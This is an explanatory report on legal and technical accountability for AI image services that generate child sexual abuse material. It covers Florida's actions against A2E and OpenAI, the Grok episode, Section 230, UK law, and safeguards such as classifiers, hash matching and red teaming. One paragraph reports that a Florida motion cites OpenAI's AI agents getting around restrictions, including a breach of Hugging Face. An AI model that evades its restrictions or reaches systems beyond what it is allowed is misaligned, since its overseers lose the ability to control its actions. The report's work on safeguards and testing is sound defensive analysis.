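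States may enforce their own laws only so far as they are consistent with Section 230. Courts have applied this limit to state criminal laws as well as civil claims. A Florida prosecutor might therefore have to show that the provider at least partly created the image, even on a theory that the company helped the user. That theory carries a risk for the state, because presenting the user as the creator gives the company an argument for immunity. Victims who sue face a similar problem, because courts have generally read Section 230's exception for federal crimes as covering prosecutions and not private suits.

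### xAI's case against its users

xAI has taken the opposite line, that the user is to blame. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to create CSAM in violation of its terms of service. Reuters, which Quartz (2026) cites, described the suit as one of the earliest by an AI company against a user over explicit content. xAI has also sued a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, who faces more than 200 criminal charges, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material*.

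In the South Carolina case, xAI argues that the man evaded its safeguards and exposed the company to legal risk and reputational damage. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it. The comparison is convenient for xAI, because user uploads are the standard case in which Section 230 protects a company.

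A contract claim can establish that the user broke his agreement with xAI, but not that he alone was at fault. The child in the picture never agreed to the terms of service, and the law often holds two parties responsible for the same harm. An Arkansas family whose child the photographer allegedly depicted is also suing xAI. Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the family, says the images were made from real photographs of the child. Michigan Public (2026) reported that new plaintiffs in the Tennessee teenagers' class action allege that xAI did not adequately share information about a suspect with the authorities.

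xAI's own figures help both sides. It claims to have suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). The company can cite these numbers as proof that it enforces its rules. A plaintiff can cite them as proof that it knew how common the misuse was.

### Uthmeier's "practical control" proposal

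The proposal that Uthmeier announced on 8 September 2026 would avoid some of these arguments about who made an image. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would make any company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime. It would mainly target companies with "practical control" over the system, so the emphasis would shift to who could have prevented the image.

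The penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business in Florida. FOX 13 News reported that a suspension would follow a conviction, and that the law might also apply to social media companies that use AI in ways that lead to crimes.

The biggest uncertainty is the state of mind that prosecutors would have to prove. A company might be guilty whenever its product contributed to a crime, or only if its managers knew about it. Uthmeier seems to care about knowledge. In WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, he asks what executives intended and how much they knew about the crimes. But those questions were about his OpenAI investigation, and nobody had drafted the legislation then. No bill text has turned up since. Unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session,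 legislators cannot consider a bill before the regular session in March 2027.

No named critic of the proposal has turned up either, perhaps because there is no text to criticise. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Who's responsible when AI goes rogue* (2026) raises the First Amendment as a complication for liability over AI-related crimes in general, but that objection is weak for CSAM showing real children. Section 230 is a more serious obstacle because a state cannot override it. Since a new criminal law cannot apply to past conduct, Florida also could not use the proposal to punish A2E for images it generated before the law took effect.

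### The UK offence aimed at image generators

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets the tool rather than the image. The section makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could apply to a hosted generator. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had used it to make an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

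The Act also deals with corporate knowledge more directly than American law does. A supplier has a defence, but it must prove that it did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that what it supplied was a generator of this kind. Directors and managers are personally guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. Internet companies that only transmit or store users' files have exemptions, but a host loses its exemption if it learns what a file is and does not promptly remove it.

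The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. The offence would probably not cover a general-purpose service that some users abuse, even if the company's precautions were poor, but Uthmeier's proposal could.

The generator offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, and it is unclear whether ministers have set a date since. Some other parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on separate offences covering tools for faking intimate images.

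The United States has no federal equivalent, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill senators reintroduced in May 2025, would expand the liability of providers that host, store or promote CSAM. The European Union was still negotiating a ban on models designed to produce CSAM when the report was published.

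### One provider at three levels of knowledge

Suppose a company runs another developer's model, lets users upload photographs, and forbids sexual images of minors in its terms. In August 2026, a user in Florida makes two illegal images with the model, one an altered photograph of a real child and the other a realistic image of an invented child.

If no employee has seen the requests and nobody has complained, the company did not intend to make the two pictures its system produced, and it cannot have knowingly helped with a crime it did not know about. The real child's family could still sue for negligence. Their case would depend largely on whether the company took the precautions a careful provider would take, and filters would be evidence of care. A prosecutor might try the transmission offence over the invented child, arguing that the company should have known. That argument would be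 hard to support if the company had reasonable checks, and easier if it had none.

If the child's parent emails the company to identify the account and a support worker reads the message, the company probably now knows about that account. The warning does not make it guilty of helping with pictures it had already produced, and the helper theory still fails if it promptly closes the account and looks for similar ones. But the negligence standard becomes more demanding, because the next such picture will be easier to foresee. Any copies on its servers are also a new problem, because the company can no longer say it doesn't know what they are.

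Suppose the parent writes three more times, but the company leaves the account open and keeps collecting the subscription, and the user makes more pictures. The case for the helper theory is then strong, because each new picture is another act of assistance to a customer whose crimes the company knows about. A prosecutor could also call the company the maker because it knew more illegal pictures would follow, but it is uncertain whether a Florida court would accept that as intentional creation. The family's negligence claim would be very strong. Federal prosecutors could ignore Section 230, but the family and the state would still have to deal with it.

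The kind of warning matters as much as the number of warnings. If the company had instead ignored several news articles that described misuse of its service but identified no accounts, the negligence claim would still be strong. The helper theory would be much weaker, because the company would know that crimes were happening but not which customers were committing them.

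## What a state attorney general can do to an AI company

Florida's attorney general can accuse a company in public, demand its records, sue it, ask a judge to restrict its business, or have his prosecutors investigate it for a crime. He can make an accusation without proof, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The accusation is the only one of these steps he is known to have taken against A2E.

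### Accusations and subpoenas

No law requires an attorney general to produce evidence before accusing a company at a press conference. The accusation can warn parents, prompt witnesses to come forward and scare away the company's customers, banks and suppliers. It can hurt a company anywhere because it does not depend on a court, but it cannot force the company to do anything.

The company has little legal recourse if the accusation is false. In McNayr v. Kelly (1966), the Florida Supreme Court gave executive officials absolute protection from defamation suits over statements connected with their duties. The Florida Bar's rules forbid lawyers from making public statements that would seriously prejudice a trial, but they generally allow lawyers to announce an investigation.

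The attorney general's main civil powers come from the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It lets him issue a subpoena before suing anyone, without a judge's approval. The Florida Senate's *Investigative powers of enforcing authority* (2024) requires "reason to believe" that someone has broken the Act, and a complaint from the public can be enough. The company has at least five working days to ask a circuit court (a Florida trial court) to narrow the subpoena or set it aside.

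The state could use a subpoena to find out what filters an image service used, how many complaints it received and what its staff did about them. A company that hides or destroys records to evade the subpoena faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 plus legal costs, which is little for a large firm. The state can apply more pressure by getting a court order to comply, since disobeying the order is contempt. If the records are outside Florida, the company may let investigators examine them where they are. A foreign company with no ties to Florida might ignore the subpoena.

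Civil subpoenas can also make a later prosecution harder. If a witness refuses to answer because the answer may incriminate him, the office can ask a court to make him testify. Prosecutors then cannot use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him, except in a perjury prosecution. An attorney general who might want to charge a company's executives therefore has a reason not to compel their testimony. The company itself has no privilege against self-incrimination.

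### Civil suits and injunctions

To win a civil suit under the Act, the state has to show that a deceptive, unfair or unconscionable business practice more likely than not took place. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out the tests:

- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment.
- It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.
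- It is unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the contract terms unreasonably favour the other side.

Deception would be the natural claim against an image service that promised to block sexual images of minors and did not. If the company made no such promise, an unfairness claim would fit better. The injury to a child is obvious, and no legitimate benefit could outweigh it. But the child is usually not the customer, and the user who uploaded the photograph received the image he wanted, so the state would have to persuade a court that the law protects the child in the picture as well as the customer.

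The state does not have to prove that the company knew about the images. According to the Florida Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), a wilful violation costs up to $10,000, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted every image as a violation, 1,000 images could cost $10 million. A provider that never looked at its logs is therefore much more exposed to civil penalties than to criminal liability, though it could still try to invoke Section 230.

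The Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023) also allows a judge to freeze a company's assets, appoint someone to run it, restrict its owners' future business or dissolve it. A company that broke the Act through an honest error, despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, has to give up only what it gained from the violation. Good filters could therefore save a provider a lot of money.

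Many such cases settle. The attorney general can drop an investigation in return for a written promise to obey the law, sometimes with a payment. The promise is not evidence that the company did anything wrong, but breaking it later would be evidence of a new violation. A settlement with A2E could end the matter without establishing whether the accusation was true.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary one before trial if the state is likely to win, the harm would otherwise be irreparable, damages would not be an adequate substitute, and the order serves the public interest. Some Florida appeals courts presume irreparable harm when the state is enforcing a consumer law, so the main dispute is whether the state is likely to win.

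Injunctions under the Act apply throughout Florida unless the judge orders otherwise. A judge could order an image service to stop altering photographs of children, or to stop serving Florida. Compliance with the second order would be easier to check, but that order would protect fewer children, because users in other states could still upload photographs of children who live in Florida.

### The Office of Statewide Prosecution

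The attorney general's prosecutors can investigate only certain crimes. The Florida Senate's *Office of Statewide Prosecution* (2024) lists these crimes, including any offence in chapter 827 of the statutes that involves the internet. That chapter covers the creation of AI-generated CSAM. The crime must usually involve at least two of the state's judicial circuits, but the law treats a listed crime connected to the internet as happening in all of them. A2E's service would therefore almost certainly fall within the prosecutors' powers.

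Prosecutors can open an investigation on a suspicion, then summon witnesses, demand evidence, grant immunity and file charges. To convict a company, they would have to prove every element of the offence, including intent or knowledge, which is hard to show in cases against providers. A company cannot go to prison, so the main punishment would be a fine, but prosecutors can also charge employees who were personally involved.

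The statewide prosecutor's office is not independent of Uthmeier. He appoints the prosecutor from a judicial commission's list of at least three nominees and can remove that person before the four-year term ends.

### Companies outside Florida

A Florida court can hear a civil case against a defendant from outside the state only if the case passes two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in Venetian Salami v. Parthenais (1989). The state's "long-arm" statute must cover the defendant's conduct, and constitutional due process must allow the case, as the legal blog post *Florida Case Continuous and Systematic Contacts* (2022) explains.

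Florida's long-arm statute covers anyone who does business or commits a civil wrong in the state. It also covers some injuries that a company causes in Florida from elsewhere while seeking customers or providing services in the state, according to *2-2 Florida's Long-Arm Statute*, a chapter on legal malpractice suits. Due process generally requires that the company deliberately dealt with the state and that the case relates to those dealings.

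In its suit against OpenAI, Florida claims jurisdiction over five OpenAI companies, all headquartered in San Francisco, and their chief executive, Sam Altman, who lives in California. It bases jurisdiction over the companies on ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida and the revenue they bring in, and jurisdiction over Altman on his alleged personal role in the decisions that caused harm there. A2E presumably has far fewer Florida users, but selling them subscriptions might be enough to establish jurisdiction. Merely running a website that people in Florida can open is a weaker basis.

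Courts in other US states generally have to honour a Florida civil judgment, but foreign courts do not. If A2E is overseas and has no US assets, the state could win by default and recover nothing.

Criminal law has similar limits. Florida can prosecute an offence that takes place partly within the state, so sending an illegal image to a user in Miami would probably qualify wherever the server was. Florida can ask another state to hand over an executive, but if the executive is abroad, Florida needs the federal government's help and usually an extradition treaty.

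### The OpenAI investigation and lawsuit

The OpenAI case shows most of these powers in use. Uthmeier announced an investigation in early April 2026, citing suicide and self-harm among minors, the possible use of ChatGPT by the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and a risk that China's government could exploit OpenAI's data. OpenAI defended its safety work and promised to cooperate, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*.

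About two weeks later, on 21 April, he announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI had aided the shooting. His prosecutors had read the alleged gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and he said a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that he called the possible criminality of a language model "uncharted territory" and would decide whether the company was liable after seeing what the subpoenas produced.

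The subpoenas were mostly about what the company knew and did. The Florida Attorney General's Office demanded two years of policies and training materials on cooperating with the police and on users' threats to harm themselves or others. It also demanded organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff, which would help prosecutors find out who was responsible for acting on a dangerous conversation. A similar demand to an image service could show whether any employee had received a warning about a user.

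On 1 June the state filed its civil suit in Highlands County, in rural central Florida. The 83-page complaint has ten counts, including four under the unfair-practices law and others for negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding its dangers, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state seeks damages, civil penalties and a permanent injunction.

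The two sides then spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had disclaimed any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that a federal judge had returned the case to state court by mid-September. Even a well-resourced attorney general can therefore wait months for a court to consider his evidence.

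On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The ban on development would reach well beyond Florida's consumers, since OpenAI is based in California and sells the same models everywhere.

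Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The motion cites incidents in which the company's AI agents got around restrictions, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The incidents are good evidence against a claim that the technology is reliably safe, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT's customers in Florida suffered an injury.

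The motion also argues that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such restrictions, since its leaders had called for government limits on AI. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, "not just one company". The distinction is fair because a company can support a rule that binds its competitors too without agreeing to an order that binds only itself. OpenAI had also recently paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which makes an emergency order look less necessary.

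It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the motion. No criminal charge against OpenAI has turned up either.

OpenAI's defence in three private suits over the same shooting suggests what it may argue against the state. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company told a federal court in Florida that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. An image service could also argue that it is not a product, but it could not use the first argument, because making a sexual image of a child is itself the crime, not a later misuse of factual information.

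### Grok and the 35 attorneys general

The closest precedent for the accusation against A2E involves Grok. In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI owns, made it easy to have Grok alter posted pictures, and many users used this to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in that period. They used AI software to classify the sample, found that about 65% of it was sexualised, and scaled the result up. About 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, which implies some 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance alone could shift that total by about a fifth in either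 direction.

The estimate is not a count of crimes, because the researchers' definition of "sexualised" was much broader than the legal definitions of CSAM and obscenity. They also did not examine users' requests, so they could not tell how many images lacked consent. The scale still seems roughly right, since The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

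California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter demands that a company stop, but only a court can enforce it. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced an investigation on 15 January.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia sent xAI a joint letter, which the Wisconsin Department of Justice describes in *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026). They relied on press reports and accused xAI of using Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. They asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. Arizona signed, but Florida and California did not.

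xAI had already begun to respond. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced a block on revealing edits of photographs of real people. The attorneys general acknowledged that its measures seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurances that they would last. They had reason to worry. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and other consenting adults, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and then in 29 of 43 in a second round.

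It is unclear whether the California or Arizona investigation has led to a lawsuit or a penalty. The states probably contributed to the changes at xAI, but it is hard to say how much, because regulators abroad, journalists and X's users were pressing the company at the same time.

### What the accusations established

The accusation against xAI was easy to check because the images were on a public network, where researchers and reporters could count them without relying on an attorney general. A private image service returns each picture only to the person who requested it, so outsiders cannot count A2E's images the same way.

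The evidence against OpenAI is less direct, but the state has at least published a detailed complaint that the company can answer. The state makes its claims from personal knowledge only where they concern public statements by OpenAI and Altman. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the claims are true but has no first-hand knowledge of them.

In April, Uthmeier also raised the risk from China's government and the use of ChatGPT in connection with CSAM, but none of the lawsuit's ten counts is about either. The state may have lacked evidence, or it may have thought other claims were easier to win. Allegations at a press conference do not reliably predict what the state will later try to prove.

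The public has even less evidence about A2E, because none has emerged beyond the accusation that Waagmeester reported. The accusation is some evidence of wrongdoing, since an attorney general would look foolish if it proved false, but it is much weaker than the evidence the public had on Grok or OpenAI.

### Filling a federal gap or punishing by publicity

Uthmeier says this kind of enforcement is necessary because companies will not restrain themselves. In the video announcing his September motion, he asked the court to do what OpenAI "will not do for itself". Walker and Lotz noted that the federal government had declined to enact guardrails, which leaves states to test how far their existing powers go.

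Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, thinks federal lawmakers should take the lead. In 2026, the state Senate passed a bill of AI consumer protections that Governor DeSantis supported, but it stalled in the House. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting state demands, but it would not help victims until Congress passed it.

Federal law leaves less of a gap for states to fill on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than on chatbots in general, because it already prohibits much of that material. The gap is mainly in what providers must do to prevent it. A state suit could help settle what those duties are, and a state subpoena could uncover facts that federal prosecutors have not looked for.

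The main worry about publicity is that announcing an accusation can badly damage a business before any hearing. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn raised this concern about federal agencies in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) and called for clear standards for when and how they announced accusations. Courts have occasionally intervened in investigations. In Media Matters v. Paxton (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A company accused of producing CSAM would find it much harder to win on that ground, since producing it is not protected speech.

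Gellhorn's worry applies more to A2E than to OpenAI. OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users and can afford a long public fight. A small image service might lose its bank or its hosting company within days, and if the state never filed a case, no court would clear it. But waiting for a verdict could leave a dangerous service running for years while more children are harmed.

An attorney general can reduce this conflict by publishing some of the basis for an accusation. Uthmeier's office did this in April when it listed the documents it was demanding from OpenAI. The office could similarly disclose how many A2E images it found, when the service made them and whether they showed real children, without releasing any image or identifying a victim.

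## What safeguards an image service can apply

A provider can act against illegal images when it chooses a model, when a user sends a request or uploads a photograph, when the model finishes a picture, and when an account shows signs of misuse. Each check misses some illegal images and wrongly stops some lawful ones, so careful providers combine several. OpenAI reported doing this in 2022 for its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It filtered sexual content out of the training data, screened requests and finished images, hired outside testers and suspended suspicious users. Other researchers later showed that some sexual content still got through, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used the service on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

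### The model and its training data

An image model can combine things that it learned separately. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that a model that recognises both children and sexual activity can combine them unless safeguards prevent it. Removing known CSAM from the training data is therefore only a minimum. A developer can also remove all sexual pictures, which leaves the model much less to combine but makes it worse at generating lawful nudity, including some art and medical illustration.

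It is unclear how thorough the removal has to be. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. After her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

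Senator Cornyn of Texas says many developers do not screen their training data for harmful material because they have so much data. He and Senator Andy Kim have introduced a bill that would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance on finding and removing known CSAM, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Cleaning a dataset after developers have trained models on it helps less. Researchers found CSAM in one major dataset in December 2023, and its owners released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the old one.

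A provider that runs another company's model cannot redo the training. It can choose a different model or try "unlearning", which means training the finished model further to suppress an ability. Kamachee and colleagues note that most unlearning methods are fragile. This weakness is most serious when people can download the weights and retrain the model, which users of a hosted service cannot do.

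### Does the choice of model affect misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering adult content out of a model's training data predictably reduces how much people use the model to make sexual images. Their best evidence comes from three generations of one company's image model. The company trained the first on barely filtered web data, removed adult content before training the second, and seems to have included it again for the third. On a large site for sharing models and images, searches for three terms related to nudity returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third.

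These totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because the second generation may have been unpopular for other reasons. A fairer measure is the ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions that users had adapted from each model. It was 0.49 for the first generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.69 for the third. The difference is still large, but far less than a thousandfold.

The study, released in December 2025, is mostly about video. The researchers chose ten popular families of open-weight video models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They counted search results for each model in three general and three sexual communities on Reddit, on the sharing site, and on an archive of that site. They divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the general results, so a score above 1 means people use the model disproportionately for sexual content.

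The study names four models as disproportionately used in this way, but only one scored above 1 on all three of the study's measures. The other three did so on just one each. Even the leading model scored only 1.04 for finished videos on the sharing site, where it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the rest. Its dominance there seems to come mostly from general popularity.

The researchers also looked for safeguards in the ten developers' technical reports and wrote to all ten. One report had a single sentence on filtering sexual content out of training data. Another developer, the only one to reply, mentioned unspecified filtering in a brief email. One report described testing for sexual content and CSAM in some detail. None of the reports mentioned unlearning or a staged release, in which a developer watches how a limited group uses a model before publishing the weights.

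Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train a realistic video model without effective filtering, add no adequate safeguards afterwards and then publish the weights. Sites that distribute such models without policing them worsen the harm.

The researchers argue that one company's caution still helps when unsafe models are already available, because obstacles deter casual users, many of whom are teenagers. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The argument is convincing for a teenager acting on impulse but much less so for a determined offender. When one sharing site banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, where some stayed up for almost five months.

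The evidence that companies' choices affect misuse is stronger than the evidence that they do so predictably. The study is observational, covers English-language sites, and uses sexual content in general as a stand-in for abusive content. Most developers had also disclosed too little about their safeguards for the study to compare them with the results. A hosted service has more ways to control its users than someone who publishes model weights, but the Grok episode showed that a hosted service can also fail badly.

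### Checks on requests

Software can check a request before the model runs. The simplest kind looks for forbidden words or combinations of words. A more capable kind, called a classifier, is trained on examples to estimate how likely it is that a user is requesting something forbidden.

A request check relies on the user's wording, so it misses a request whose wording gives no sign of its purpose. It also cannot stop the model from returning something sexual in response to an innocent request. The people it wrongly flags tend to be those who mention children and bodies for good reasons, such as a parent who wants a beach scene or a charity preparing a leaflet about abuse.

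The main advantage of this check is that it can prevent the image from being made. It also leaves a record of what the user wanted, which can help the police and later show what the company had reason to know.

### Uploaded photographs and hash matching

Hash matching is the standard way to find CSAM that somebody has already identified. Software reduces each file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from known illegal images. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks, so a resized copy usually still matches. The company doing the matching needs only the list, not the illegal images.

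False matches are rare, but the method misses anything not on the list. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes this limit in a system for border officers, which checks a phone or laptop against a police database of known CSAM in about 15 seconds. The system does not detect newly made material that the police have not yet added.

Hash matching compares images with lists of known CSAM. It can stop a user from uploading listed images to be altered, and it can recognise a generated image that investigators have already catalogued. It cannot detect a newly generated image or a lawful school photograph that a user wants to turn into CSAM, because neither is on a list.

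A provider can avoid much of this problem by refusing to make sexual edits of any uploaded photograph of a person. This rule also protects adults, whose consent the provider cannot easily check. However, it blocks some lawful uses, such as an adult editing a picture of himself, and it still depends on software recognising that the result is sexual.

### Finished images and apparent age

A classifier can examine the finished picture before the user receives it. This check catches illegal images regardless of how the user worded the request, but by then the image already exists on the company's server.

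The classifier has to determine whether the picture is sexual and, which is harder, whether anyone in it is under 18. An invented person has no date of birth, so the software, like a jury under section 827.072, can only go by how old the figure looks. A real child in an altered photograph has an actual age, but the company usually doesn't know it.

Estimates of apparent age are least useful near the legal threshold of 18, because many 16-year-olds look 20 and vice versa. A cautious provider can set its limit well above 18, for example by blocking every sexual image in which a figure looks younger than 25. This misses fewer minors but also blocks many more images of adults.

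Such a classifier is also hard to build, because most companies cannot lawfully keep the images needed to train and test it. Thorn, a non-profit that makes child-protection software, told Mithani that its engineers have to wait, when a model performs badly, for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM.

### An example with a million images a day

Suppose that a service makes a million images a day and that 100 of them are illegal. Its classifier catches 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented.

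The classifier catches 95 illegal images and misses five. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 lawful images, or about 5,000. Fewer than one in 50 of the roughly 5,095 flags is correct, even though the classifier classifies about 99.5% of all images correctly. Most flags are wrong because lawful images outnumber illegal ones by almost 10,000 to one.

The company can make the classifier stricter or more lenient, but for a given classifier this exchanges one kind of error for the other:

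| Setting | Illegal images caught | Illegal images missed | Lawful images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 2%) | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |

Even the strict setting misses about 365 illegal images a year, so a single illegal image from a service is weak evidence that the company had no safeguards. Thousands of such images, or an obvious request that repeatedly produced one, would be much stronger evidence.

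Combining the two checks lets fewer illegal images through. If a request check stops 90 of the 100 illegal images before they are generated, only ten reach the classifier, which at the middle setting would miss about one every two days. In practice it would probably miss more, because the requests that pass the first check are likely to include the hardest cases for the second.

When 98% of flags are wrong, an unreviewed flag is weak evidence that a company knew what a particular picture showed, though ignoring every flag might still count as wilful blindness.

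### Accounts and human reviewers

An account's history can reveal misuse that is unclear from any single picture. One blocked request may be a mistake, but 30 from the same account in an evening probably aren't. The provider can then warn the user, limit the account or close it.

At the middle setting, a customer who makes 200 lawful images a day would be wrongly flagged about once a day, so closing accounts after one flag would soon remove the service's busiest customers. Banned users can also return under another name, though verifying identities or payment cards makes this harder. If people reach the service through another company's app, the provider may have to either cut off everyone who uses the app or rely on the app's owner to find the flagged user.

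Human reviewers can consider context that software misses, such as whether a flagged picture is a medical diagram. But at 30 seconds a picture, reviewing the 5,095 daily flags would take more than 42 hours of work a day. Reviewers also disagree about how old an invented person looks, and the work can be traumatic. When reviewers confirm a case, the company has a duty to report it.

### Adult content and protection for minors

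Allowing lawful sexual images of adults makes it harder for a provider to enforce a ban on sexual images of children. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual adult images as to make abusive ones, so a service that sells adult images cannot rely on its model being unable to make abusive ones. It depends more on its other checks, above all on the estimate of apparent age.

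In the invented example, if 50,000 of the million daily images are lawful sexual images of adults and all 5,000 wrong flags fall on them, the service wrongly flags one in ten of those lawful images. Its paying customers will complain, and the company will be tempted to loosen the classifier. A service that bans all sexual images has less need to judge age, since it can block the image whatever the person's age.

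A company's written rules, its records of refused requests and closed accounts, its treatment of uploaded photographs, and the results of any tests are better evidence of whether it protects minors than "uncensored" marketing like A2E.ai's. Such marketing does not by itself show that protections are missing, but a company that used it and had none of this other evidence would be in a very weak position.

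### A poorly moderated platform in 2024

In 2024 the investigative group Bellingcat described an image service that apparently had almost no moderation. Anyone could open the site's gallery without logging in. Archived copies showed AI-generated CSAM there from December 2023, and Bellingcat saw no attempt at moderation until the end of July 2024. The gallery also displayed users' requests, and many made their purpose plain, so even a simple request check would probably have stopped some of them.

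The company made money from these users. Its most expensive plans allowed sexual requests and let customers hide their images from the gallery. According to posts under the name of a man linked to the site, its income was $2,000–3,000 a month, including advertising. A company in Singapore apparently owned the site, and people connected with it also seemed to work for a business in Vietnam. Bellingcat could not establish how much the people behind the service knew about the illegal images, and they did not answer its questions.

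Other companies put most of the visible pressure on the site. Its card payment page stopped working in late July. Google closed its advertising account, and Google and Microsoft removed the images from their search results after Bellingcat contacted them. On 11 September the site showed a notice that its account had been suspended. It returned the next day without the illegal images and with a disclaimer that it was not responsible for what users generated.

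The site's paid plans still offered private images and sexual requests, although customers could no longer pay for them. The clean-up does not prove that users had stopped making CSAM, since new images could have been private. No later report of a prosecution or lawsuit against the company has turned up.

### Why testing is legally risky

A company can test its safeguards by red teaming, which means having testers act as hostile users would. If a tester gets the service to produce CSAM, however, the tester may have committed a crime. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers in the UK could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing for safety. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament warned that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

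Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* are meant to solve this. They allow a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent images of children and possessing a tool built to generate them. The minister can charge fees, and can attach conditions to an authorisation or withdraw it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers.

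The two sections took effect on 29 June 2026, but they protect nobody until the minister makes regulations, and none appear to have been made yet. They also permit testing without requiring it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The Internet Watch Foundation has offered to audit models independently before and after release.

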